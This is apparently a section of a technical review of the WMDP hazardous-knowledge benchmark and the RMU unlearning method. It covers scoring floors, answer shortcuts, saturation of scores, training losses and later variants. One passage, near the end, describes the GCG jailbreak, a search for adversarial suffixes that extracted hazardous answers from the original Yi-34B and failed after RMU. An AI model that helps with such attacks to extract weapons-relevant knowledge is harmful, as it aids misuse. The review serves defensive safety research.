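The team revised the benchmark twice soon after its first release. In March 2024 it corrected a fault in how it had shuffled the answer options in the cybersecurity part. Li and colleagues describe a larger revision, made on 23 April 2024, in the notes to their published code. They repaired formatting and character-encoding errors, removed cybersecurity questions that were too long to process in fixed-size batches, and removed biology questions that had too little potential for misuse, with thanks to people at Google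 DeepMind and OpenAI. The revisions cut 489 questions, or about 12%, leaving 3,668. On the same day RMU replaced CUT, the group's original unlearning method, so a CUT score from March and an RMU score from May differ in both the method and the set of questions. The revision also shows that harmless questions had got past the expert reviewers, who had been looking mainly for questions that were too dangerous.

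### Text to forget

An unlearning method needs training data, so Li and colleagues collected text. Their biology forget set consists of papers from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, including those the experts used to write the WMDP questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) count 24,453 documents in the set. Access to it requires registration, but the questions are public.

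For cybersecurity, the team searched GitHub for passages containing terms from offensive security. Because keyword matches would also include licences, reading lists and passing mentions, they had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for usable technical detail, and kept only those that scored 9 or 10. This filter selects for procedures, which triples leave out. It also means that the material later used to remove knowledge from other models depended on one model's ratings.

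Each forget set has a matching retain set. In biology, this is a sample of general papers that excludes those in the forget set and any that matched keywords for the hazardous topics. In cybersecurity, it covers subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development. RMU ended up using general Wikipedia text instead of these retain sets. The team also prepared three harmless subjects, economics, law and physics, with forget sets made from openly licensed textbooks and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Researchers can use these to develop a method without handling dangerous material.

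The training does not use the WMDP questions. No one knows in advance what an attacker will ask, and a model that had forgotten only the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP would still answer nearly everything an attacker might ask. Training on the questions would also make them useless as a measure, since a low score might only mean the model had learned to get those particular questions wrong. Li and colleagues wanted forgetting to generalise from a limited sample of text to a whole field.

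The biology results are a weaker test of this than they may appear. Because the forget set contains the papers behind the questions, a low score shows that forgetting carried over from a paper to a question about that paper. It is little evidence of forgetting in areas of virology that the forget set misses. The cybersecurity part is a somewhat better test, since its forget set came from a keyword search rather than the question writers' sources.

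### The withheld questions

The reviewers had removed 122 biology questions from the dataset because they contained sensitive information. Li and colleagues kept these as a private test to check whether the middle level of danger can stand in for the highest. They gave the withheld questions and WMDP-Bio to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after applying RMU. The model's accuracy on the two sets was similar both before and after unlearning. They conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

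The comparison does rule out one bad outcome, in which a model forgets the published questions but still answers the sensitive ones. It doesn't establish much more. It covers one model, one unlearning method and one of the three domains. With only 122 questions, the sampling error is about 9 percentage points either way, so a moderate difference between the sets could have gone unnoticed. The same experts wrote both sets in the same format and presumably from much the same literature. The result would also look the same if RMU had disabled the model on anything resembling virology instead of removing only hazardous knowledge. It did roughly that, since the model's score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions also fell to about chance.

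A stronger check would use private questions from papers outside the forget set and would test, on several models, several methods, including some that leave knowledge of ordinary virology intact.

### What a low score shows

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. The questions have four options, so the lowest expected score is 25%, the result of guessing, and unlearning papers commonly treat that as the target. This target is right only if every question tests something hazardous and a model without the hazardous knowledge can do no better than guess, but neither condition is quite true.

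Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, examined a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged that 20 of them, or 16%, tested harmless knowledge, such as everyday computer commands. An ideally unlearned model would guess on the other 108 and answer these 20 as well as before. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, had started with 58% on the whole test. If it was no better than that on the harmless questions, its ideal score is

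$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 0.30$$

The harmless questions are mostly basic, so Gemma probably knew more of them than that. If it knew all 20, the ideal score rises to 37%. A score of 25% would then mean that unlearning had removed harmless knowledge.

Easley and Farquhar have a stake in this calculation, because their own unlearning method left Gemma at about 37%, the top of the range they call ideal. They also classified the questions themselves, and with a sample of 128, the true share of harmless questions could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. Still, the lower estimate of 30% barely changes across that range, and WMDP's own category of background knowledge accounts for 14% of the cybersecurity questions, although not all of those are necessarily harmless. The right floor also varies with the model. Zephyr-7B began at 44%, and the same cautious formula gives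 it a floor of 28%, almost exactly its score after RMU.

The other weak point is that some questions can be answered by guessing from the options. The longest option is correct in 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions, according to O'Brien and colleagues, while *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) gives 42%. Someone who knew no biology and always chose the longest option would therefore score well above chance. Options such as "all of the above" are also usually correct where they occur, and a small model, Gemma 2B, tended to choose them wherever they appeared in the list. Gemma answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of those, it still chose the correct option in every order when the researchers removed the question and left only the options.

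O'Brien and colleagues repeated that last test with three larger models. Shown only the four options, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, since its training data ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues set these aside because models could answer them using shortcuts, and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

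They then gave both groups of questions to models of their own with 6.9 billion parameters. One had learned from ordinary text. The others had learned from text without most of its hazardous biology, which a stricter or a looser filter had removed before training. Their accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Training text | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
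| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strict filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Looser filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The first column suggests that 25% is too low a baseline for a model that lacks hazardous knowledge. Models that had seen little of the hazardous material still scored about 40%. Some of that score could reflect real knowledge that slipped past the filters, but another test suggests that most of it came from skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make sense only when the options are visible. For the remaining 1,076, they gave the model the question alone and measured the probability it assigned to each answer, corrected for length. On this version, the filtered models performed at chance.

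The shortcut questions still have some value, because a model given four statements about viruses may use knowledge of the subject to pick the only true one. The table supports this reading. Strict filtering lowered accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by fewer than 9 on the rest. If style alone gave away the answers, removing biology from the training text should have made little difference to the shortcut group. The remaining 868 questions are fairer but harder, and a model of this size had little of the knowledge they test even without filtering.

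A model could also score low because it is unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the ordinary model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that touched on the hazardous topics. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. The filtered models, at least, score low because they lack the knowledge.

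It is harder to say the same of a model whose activations an unlearning method has disrupted. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that pushes the activations on hazardous text away from their original directions. It lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions more than filtering did, but when the options were hidden, filtering lowered accuracy slightly more. Circuit breaking would produce this pattern if it interfered with test-taking on biological text as well as with the knowledge. RMU left Zephyr-7B at 31% on WMDP-Bio, well below the 40% that O'Brien's filtered models reached. The models are too different for a close comparison, but a model that lacked the knowledge and could still reason should probably have scored higher than 31%. A score near 25% may mean that the model can no longer read the question properly.

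WMDP also measures only what a model can recall unaided, not what it can do with information from elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from abstracts in the biology forget set and tested their filtered models with and without the relevant abstract. The models did well when they were given the abstract. Many current systems can search the web, and for them a low score is reassuring only about information that is hard to find, although someone who can find the text also has less need of a model to repeat it.

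### What a high score shows

Li and colleagues never claimed that a high score proves a model is dangerous. A model might know all the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. This was a substantial reservation in 2024, but it has become less reassuring as models have got better at reasoning. A multiple-choice test can't measure the size of that change.

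Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, agree that the evidence is lopsided, since they regard poor performance on such benchmarks as a good sign but strong performance as highly ambiguous. Many WMDP questions remind them of a science quiz, perhaps because the benchmark was meant to help develop unlearning, not to measure laboratory skill. Li and colleagues had tried to include some of the knowledge needed to troubleshoot experiments, but recognising the right answer among four is very different from noticing what has gone wrong in an experiment.

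Ho and Berg find the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative. It comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also worked on WMDP, and asks about practical problems in virology experiments, often with images and often about things that experts know but seldom write down. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. A later OpenAI model, which SecureBio tested before its release, scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. The best models have therefore had no great difficulty going from recalling facts to giving practical advice, which WMDP could not have shown.

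Someone with written advice still needs manual skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg note that existing evaluations hardly measure either, but they suspect that sceptics overrate the importance of manual skill. Li and colleagues had anticipated the point about equipment. They replied that automation and contract laboratories may make equipment easier to obtain, that some knowledge helps people get around such obstacles, and that knowing about a worse pathogen raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. These are reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't show how much harm a given score implies.

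Experiments with people get closer to an answer because they measure what a person can do with a model's help, which is much nearer to the original worry than a model's own exam score. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices who could use language models did better on biosecurity-related tasks than novices with only the internet, and in some cases better than experts. Nathaniel Li, the first author of the WMDP paper, also worked on this study. All the tasks could be done at a computer, so it remains an open question whether models help novices with laboratory work.

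The strongest models now have little room left to improve on WMDP. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions, 64.7% on chemistry and 55.3% on cybersecurity. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each. The paper lists WMDP-Bio among the tests showing signs of saturation, meaning that scores are so close to the ceiling that they no longer separate better models from worse. Ho and Berg drew the same conclusion about WMDP in June 2025. Some of the rise in scores may not reflect knowledge, since the questions have been public since 2024 and newer models may have been trained on them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found more broadly that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks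 had stopped being informative and that recent progress was concentrated in the difficult ones.

Developers have nevertheless kept reporting WMDP results. Ho and Berg counted it among the three public benchmarks that appeared most often in developers' biological risk evaluations, with VCT and LAB-Bench, a test of research skills in biology. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded one developer's use of WMDP, and in November the institute listed another evaluation that included the biology and chemistry parts. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also has a section on WMDP under biology and chemistry, but its cybersecurity chapter relies on CyberGym and HackerBench instead. Cybersecurity, the largest part of WMDP, thus seems to be the part that matters least to this developer, perhaps because a company can now let a model attempt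 a cyber task and see whether it succeeds, which is far harder to arrange safely in biology.

A score near the ceiling is of little use to a developer trying to judge whether a new model is dangerous. Unlearning researchers are less affected, because they compare the same model before and after treatment, and a high starting score gives them more to remove. They have more trouble interpreting low scores. A model that scores 30% may lack the knowledge, be confused, or still have knowledge that its answers don't reveal.

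## How representation misdirection works

The meaning of a score near chance depends partly on what the unlearning method does inside the model. RMU and its predecessor CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning) both fine-tune a model until hazardous text produces abnormal activations at one of its layers. RMU works about as well as CUT, even though it uses a random vector instead of activations that were intended to be meaningful.

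### Steering towards a novice

CUT borrows from research on steering, which found that some concepts, such as truthfulness or sentiment, correspond to directions among a model's activations. Adding a vector in such a direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Li and colleagues looked for a direction that would stand for ignorance of a subject. They gave the original model two short prompts, one telling it that it was a novice at some topic and the other that it was an expert, and subtracted one activation from the other:

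$$h_{\text{control}} = M_{\text{frozen}}(\text{novice prompt}) - M_{\text{frozen}}(\text{expert prompt})$$

Here $M_{\text{frozen}}$ is the activation at a chosen layer $\ell$ of the original model, whose weights stay fixed. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic, should mostly cancel out. The topics came from the threat models behind WMDP and included "bioterrorism" and "penetration testing", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

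Training then changed a copy of the model so that a hazardous text $x_f$ would produce its original activation plus $c$ times the control vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\big\| M_{\text{updated}}(x_f) - \big(M_{\text{frozen}}(x_f) + c \cdot h_{\text{control}}\big)\big\|^2$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the forget set, and $c$ sets the size of the push. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values.

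Li and colleagues argued that a badly chosen direction might damage the model in unintended ways, and that steering towards the absence of a particular kind of knowledge should be more precise than steering in a generic direction. One reason to doubt this is that a model can play a novice without losing any knowledge, so the vector may have captured a role or a tone of voice. Another is that CUT drew a control vector at random from the whole set for each batch of text. Squared error is smallest at the average of the targets, so over many batches CUT pushed all hazardous text in roughly the same direction, whatever the text was about.

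CUT still lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the first version of the questions from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

### Why a random vector is enough

Li and colleagues ran further ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see whether it matters. They concluded that CUT worked because it increased the norm of the activations, not because it steered them in a particular direction. A random vector of the same norm as the old target did just as well, so they simplified CUT into RMU by dropping the prompts, keywords and control vectors.

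A plausible reason the norm matters so much is that each later layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it as input, then adds its own output to the stream. If the stream contains a very long vector, that vector dominates the input to every later layer, and outputs of ordinary size hardly change that input.

Li and colleagues describe the ablation in a few sentences and give no scores for it. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) test this more fully, using a loss of nearly the same form as CUT's with several vectors. One vector was random. Another represented truthfulness and consisted of the weights of a simple classifier trained to separate the activations of true answers from those of false ones. Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score on biology and cybersecurity fell from 54.4% to 25.6% with the random vector and to 28.2% with the truthfulness vector.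 For Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, the score fell from 55.7% to 25.5% and 25.0%, respectively. Truthfulness has no special connection with virology or hacking, so this is good evidence that pushing activations far in almost any direction is enough to lower WMDP scores.

They also tried the opposite, training the model to remove each activation's component along the chosen vector. With a random vector this did very little, and Zephyr still scored 50.2%. An activation with thousands of entries has hardly any component along one random direction, so removing it leaves the activation almost unchanged. This too suggests that the size of the disturbance is what lowers the score.

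The direction did affect other behaviour, however. Pushing towards truth raised Zephyr's accuracy on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 39.0% to 44.9%, whereas the random vector left it at 38.4%. Pushing from negative towards positive sentiment raised the share of negative film reviews that the model labelled as positive from 13.3% to 44.9%, compared with 16.8% for a random vector. Film reviews are not hazardous text, so the push must have leaked beyond its target. A random vector is a sensible choice partly because any leak is unlikely to push the model towards a particular concept.

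*Beyond Forgetting* includes a proof of this last point. If a unit vector $u$ with $d$ entries points in a direction chosen uniformly from all possible ones, the cosine of its angle with any given concept vector lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ with probability at least

$$1 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

for $\epsilon$ above a small threshold. With 4,096 entries, Zephyr's size, and $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is about 98.8%, so the two vectors are almost certainly close to perpendicular.

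The vector in RMU doesn't meet the condition of the proof. Its entries come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so none of them is negative, and the whole vector is then scaled to length 1. For two such vectors, the average product of matching entries is $1/4$ and the average square of an entry is $1/3$. In high dimensions their cosine is therefore very close to

$$\frac{1/4}{1/3} = 0.75$$

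which corresponds to an angle of about 41°. Two directions chosen freely would be nearly 90° apart. Every vector that RMU is at all likely to draw also lies about 30° from the vector whose entries are all equal. "Random" here means random within one narrow region, and the success of RMU by itself says little about other directions. The truth and sentiment vectors fill that gap, since they come from data and have no reason to lie in the same region.

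### The two losses and the training loop

RMU starts with two copies of a trained model. One stays frozen, and training changes the other. It draws the unit vector $u$ once and keeps it to the end. For a hazardous text $x_f$ of $L_f$ tokens, the forget loss is the squared distance of each token's activation at layer $\ell$ from the vector $c \cdot u$, averaged over the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\big\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c \cdot u \big\|^2\right]$$

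For a harmless text $x_r$ of $L_r$ tokens, the retain loss is the squared distance from the frozen model's activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\big\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \big\|^2\right]$$

The total is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the training protects harmless text.

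CUT added a push to the original activation, but RMU's target contains nothing of the original. If the training succeeded completely, every token of every hazardous text would have the same activation at layer $\ell$, and the later layers could not distinguish one word from another. This difference seems to matter less than one might expect, because *Beyond Forgetting* also got scores near chance by adding to the original. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant called Random Steering Vector, whose target is the frozen activation plus $c$ times a random unit vector.

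Neither of RMU's losses has an answer, a fact or a next word as its target. RMU lowers the probability of the text to forget only as a side effect, because the later layers get an input they cannot use, whereas gradient ascent lowers that probability directly.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of hazardous biology text and a batch of Wikipedia text.
2. Run both through the changing model as far as layer $\ell$, and run the Wikipedia text through the frozen model as well.
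3. Compute the total loss and move the weights one small step to reduce it.
4. Repeat with hazardous cybersecurity text, then return to biology.

Li and colleagues alternate between the two domains. They tried 150, 300 and 500 batches. They update only the MLPs in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, because they take MLPs to encode a model's knowledge. The loss depends on nothing after layer $\ell$, so updating only these layers saves enough memory to make the method practical for a model of 34 billion parameters.

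Small numbers show how the terms compete. Let $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $c = 6.5$, so that the target is $(3.9, 5.2, 0)$. Suppose a token of hazardous text has the activation $(1, 2, 2)$, which has norm 3. Its forget loss is

$$(1 - 3.9)^2 + (2 - 5.2)^2 + (2 - 0)^2 = 8.41 + 10.24 + 4 = 22.65$$

Suppose also that a token of Wikipedia text has the activation $(1, 2, 2)$ in the frozen model and $(1.1, 2, 1.9)$ in the updated model. Its retain loss is $0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02$, which becomes 24 when multiplied by $\alpha = 1200$. This small shift in the harmless token's activation therefore adds slightly more to the total loss than the hazardous token's remaining distance from its target.

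The next step reduces both. The gradient of the forget loss with respect to the hazardous activation is $2 \times \big((1,2,2) - (3.9,5.2,0)\big) = (-5.8, -6.4, 4)$. If training could move the activation directly, subtracting a tenth of this gradient would give $(1.58, 2.64, 1.6)$. The norm would rise from 3 to 3.47 and the forget loss would fall to 14.50. The weighted gradient on the harmless token is $(240, 0, -240)$, about 36 times as long as the forget gradient. But training can change only the weights, which process both kinds of text. Training therefore favours weight changes that affect hazardous text strongly and Wikipedia text hardly at all. If the two tokens had identical activations entering these layers, no change to the weights could satisfy both terms.

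The retain text comes from Wikipedia because Li and colleagues got better results when it differed clearly from the forget text. Using ordinary biology papers risked reteaching the model what it had just lost. But without examples of harmless biology in training, nothing in the loss separates it from hazardous biology.

The method's settings do not carry over from one model to another:

| Model | Layer $\ell$ | $c$ | $\alpha$ |
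|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

A token whose activation starts out small has a forget loss of roughly $c^2$, which is 42 for Zephyr-7B and 90,000 for the other two models. The same $\alpha$ therefore gives much less protection when $c$ is 300. On Yi-34B, activations on hazardous text stayed near their usual size for about 200 steps and then rose sharply, while those on ordinary biology and computing text stayed close to the frozen model's. Average activation size is a coarse measure, though, and gives little evidence of whether the model still understands any particular harmless subject.

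### Results on three models

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three existing methods on Zephyr-7B and then applied it to two larger models. In the multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is the letter from A to D that it gives the highest probability. They also used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's conversational replies from 1 to 10.

| Model and method | MMLU | MT-Bench | Biology | Cybersecurity |
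|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 7.33 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| with LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 39.5 |
| with SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| with SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| with RMU | 57.1 | 7.10 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 | 7.65 | 75.3 | 49.7 |
| with RMU | 70.6 | 7.59 | 30.7 | 29.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 | 8.30 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| with RMU | 67.1 | 8.17 | 34.0 | 30.8 |

The drop is easier to judge as a share of what the model scored above chance. For Zephyr-7B this is

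$$\frac{63.7 - 31.2}{63.7 - 25} \approx 84\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{44.0 - 28.2}{44.0 - 25} \approx 83\%$$

for biology and cybersecurity. By the same measure it lost 3% of its MMLU score. Yi-34B lost 89% and 84% of its hazardous score, and Mixtral 82% and 79%, so the method did not obviously get weaker on larger models. If the right floor is higher than 25%, as seems likely, RMU removed an even larger share of what it should have.

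The unlearning did not target the chemistry questions, and Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on them both before and after RMU. Mixtral dropped by only half a point and Yi-34B by about three, so RMU had not simply made the models worse at answering technical questions.

The older methods did much worse. LLMU raises the loss on the text to forget (the forget set), trains the model towards random responses to it, and adds a loss term for normal text. It removed only 11% of the above-chance biology score, and the model then got the lowest possible grade in conversation. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to give different outputs from the original on the forget set and similar outputs elsewhere. It removed about half of the above-chance biology score but only a quarter of the cybersecurity score. SSD finds the weights that matter more for the forget set and shrinks them. The model lost over half of its above-chance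 MMLU score.

This comparison was somewhat uneven. SCRUB and SSD came from work on image classification, and Li and colleagues had to adapt them to text. They tuned all the methods over a range of settings but note that SCRUB is known to perform badly when most of the relevant training data is unavailable, as it is here. SCRUB also seems to be fragile, since its MT-Bench grade fell from 7.09 in the first version of the paper to 1.43 in the revision, while its WMDP scores stayed much the same. Even so, RMU's lead is large enough that better tuning of these three methods would probably not have closed it.

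### What the later layers do with the target

Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), tried to explain why these scrambled activations lead to wrong answers. They assume that training has succeeded, so that every token of a hazardous text has the activation $cu + \varepsilon$ at layer $\ell$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. Let $g$ stand for all the later layers together and $W$ for the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token. For a small error,

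$$\text{logits} \approx W\big(g(cu) + J\varepsilon\big)$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $cu$, which converts a small change in the input into a change in the output. The term $g(cu)$ is the same for every hazardous prompt. Only the small error still varies.

Dang and colleagues conclude that the logits become random. "Nearly constant" would describe the formula better, since a fixed $u$ gives a fixed $Wg(cu)$, plus a little noise. Such a model should produce much the same nonsense whatever the question. In Li and colleagues' paper, for example, Yi-34B wrote "A More" line after line when attacked after RMU. On a multiple-choice test, a model that always picked the same letter would score about 25%.

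Their measurements are consistent with either description. They had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens in reply to each of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions and recorded the highest logit at every token. After RMU, these values were lower and varied less than in the original model, meaning the model was less confident in what it wrote.

The same reasoning explains why a jailbreak called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) fails. GCG searches for a string of nonsense to add to a prompt, using gradients to choose which token to change next. It got the original Yi-34B to answer a biology and a cybersecurity question within 50 steps, but had not succeeded against the RMU version after 2,500. Dang and colleagues point out that if the activation stays near $cu$ whatever the attacker adds, the gradient is close to zero and can't guide the search. The gradient would be just as small if the later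 layers still held everything needed for the answer, so GCG's failure is little evidence about whether the knowledge was removed.

### Layer, scale and Adaptive RMU

RMU is sensitive to the choice of layer. Dang and colleagues kept $c$ at 6.5 and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31. It worked at some of the early layers and did almost nothing from the middle of the model onwards. They found that this was because activations tend to grow as layers add to the residual stream. In the early layers, the activation norm on hazardous text starts below 6.5, and training raises it towards the target. In the later layers, the norm is already above 6.5. Training did not change it there, and the forget loss did not converge.

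They do not fully explain why a large starting norm should stop the training, but the reason may be the change required at each token. Training tries to move the token's activation from $h$ to $cu$, a change of $cu - h$. When the norm of $h$ is small compared with $c$, this change is close to $cu$ for every token, and a few MLP layers can learn to add that one fixed vector whenever the text looks hazardous. When the norm is large, the change is close to $-h$, which differs from token to token. The MLP layers would then have to cancel each activation separately, which is much harder to learn under a heavy penalty for disturbing other text.

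Scale also matters because later layers need a larger disturbance to produce the same confusion. Dang and colleagues added a fixed noise vector to the activations and found that the relative change in a layer's output shrank with depth. At layer 7, raising $c$ lowered the WMDP score faster and further, but also lowered the MMLU score. It also aligned the activations more closely with $u$. At $c = 5$ and $c = 10$, the cosine between them was close to 1 for most hazardous texts, and it was lower at smaller values of $c$. The size and direction of the activations are therefore hard to separate in RMU.

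The paper's derivation of this link between $c$ and alignment is less convincing than the measurements. It treats the later layers as approximately linear and solves for the $c$ that minimises the change in their output. This $c$ is larger when $u$ and the original activation are better aligned. The derivation therefore gives the least damaging $c$ for a given alignment, but it does not show that raising $c$ improves the alignment. Minimising damage is also an odd aim for an unlearning method.

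Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed coefficient with a multiple of the original activation's norm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\Big\| M_{\text{updated}}(x_f) - \beta\,\big\|M_{\text{frozen}}(x_f)\big\|\,u \Big\|^2$$

With $\beta = 5$, the target's norm is always five times the activation's starting norm. The activation $(1, 2, 2)$ from the earlier example has norm 3, so its target, $(9, 12, 0)$, has norm 15. Researchers still have to choose $\beta$ (Dang and colleagues tried 2, 3, 5 and 10), but they no longer need to search for a new $c$ at each layer.

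Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, an earlier draft of the paper, give the scores for every layer. A selection shows the pattern:

| Layer | RMU: biology | RMU: cyber | RMU: MMLU | Adaptive: biology | Adaptive: cyber | Adaptive: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31.3 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 |
| 5 | 34.8 | 31.0 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 24.4 | 55.0 |
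| 7 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 29.8 | 57.9 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 55.9 |
| 13 | 62.1 | 38.4 | 57.2 | 35.1 | 27.0 | 40.9 |
| 18 | 63.8 | 44.1 | 58.1 | 37.3 | 26.8 | 57.4 |
| 31 | 64.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

Scaling the target extends the range of layers at which unlearning works. At layer 18, RMU has no effect, but the adaptive version brings the cybersecurity score close to chance and removes most of the above-chance biology score. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, the adaptive version lowers the biology score by 15.6 points more than RMU does, and the cybersecurity score by 9.6 points more.

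It still lowers MMLU by 17 points at layer 13 and fails at the last layer. At layer 3, both versions remove most of the biology score but barely change the cybersecurity score, so the size of the target can't explain the difference. Perhaps a few technical words are enough to identify a virology paper, while distinguishing an attack on a program from ordinary programming takes more context than the model has gathered by layer 3. If so, RMU needs a layer late enough for the model to have recognised the subject, but early enough for the disturbance to spread.

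At layer 7, where RMU already works, the gain from Adaptive RMU is doubtful. It lowers accuracy from 28.8% to 23.7% on biology and from 28.8% to 26.5% on cybersecurity, but also lowers MMLU by 1.8 points. Dang and colleagues count this as the best result to date. But if a model without the hazardous knowledge would still score above 25%, the last few points of the reduction may reflect lost general knowledge rather than the removal of anything dangerous.

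### Newer methods measured against RMU

RMU has become a standard baseline, and several recent methods report beating it. How much that means depends on how well each group got RMU to work. The table gives three results on Zephyr-7B, each beside the RMU scores from the same paper:

| Method | Biology | Cyber | MMLU | RMU: biology | RMU: cyber | RMU: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRMU | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
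| UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| GUARD-IT | – | 26.5 | 58.1 | – | 28.2 | 57.5 |

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduce SRMU in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*. They object that RMU pushes every entry of an activation, including entries that harmless text also needs. SRMU compares the average activations on the forget and retain sets to give each entry an importance between 0 and 1. In one version, an entry's importance is high when hazardous text activates it much more strongly than harmless text does. SRMU then replaces $u$ with a vector of random plus and minus ones and multiplies each entry by its importance, so the target is large only in the important entries.

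As written, though, the loss trains entries of zero importance toward a target of zero, when the stated aim was to leave them unchanged. The improvement over RMU is also small. With 1,273 biology questions, chance can move a score near 30% by about 2.5 points either way, so a difference of 0.3 points is not evidence of improvement. The 2.2-point difference on cybersecurity is only slightly more convincing.

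UUE, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, is closer to fact editing. It inserts an extra matrix after the MLP layers of several blocks and uses a formula to compute the change to that matrix, allowing only changes that barely affect activations on the retain set. Its target is the exact opposite of the activation that would make the model more confident in the original text. In the paper's own comparison, UUE beats RMU on biology and MMLU but does worse on cybersecurity.

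The comparison uses a weak RMU baseline. RMU left Zephyr-7B at 40.9% on biology in this paper, compared with 31.2% in Li and colleagues' original, which is also lower than UUE's 37.0%. The discrepancy is larger on Yi-34B, where this paper reports 45.2% for UUE and 51.2% for RMU, but Li and colleagues reported 30.7% for RMU. The MMLU scores are not comparable between the papers because this one concentrates on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. UUE may still protect those neighbouring subjects better, but the evidence does not show that it forgets more than a well-tuned RMU.

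*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) avoids this problem by taking RMU's scores from the model that Li and colleagues published. In that comparison, RMU still compares well with negative preference optimisation, a gentler method related to gradient ascent. RMU scores 28.2% on cybersecurity and 57.1% on MMLU, compared with 33.1% and 53.1% for negative preference optimisation.

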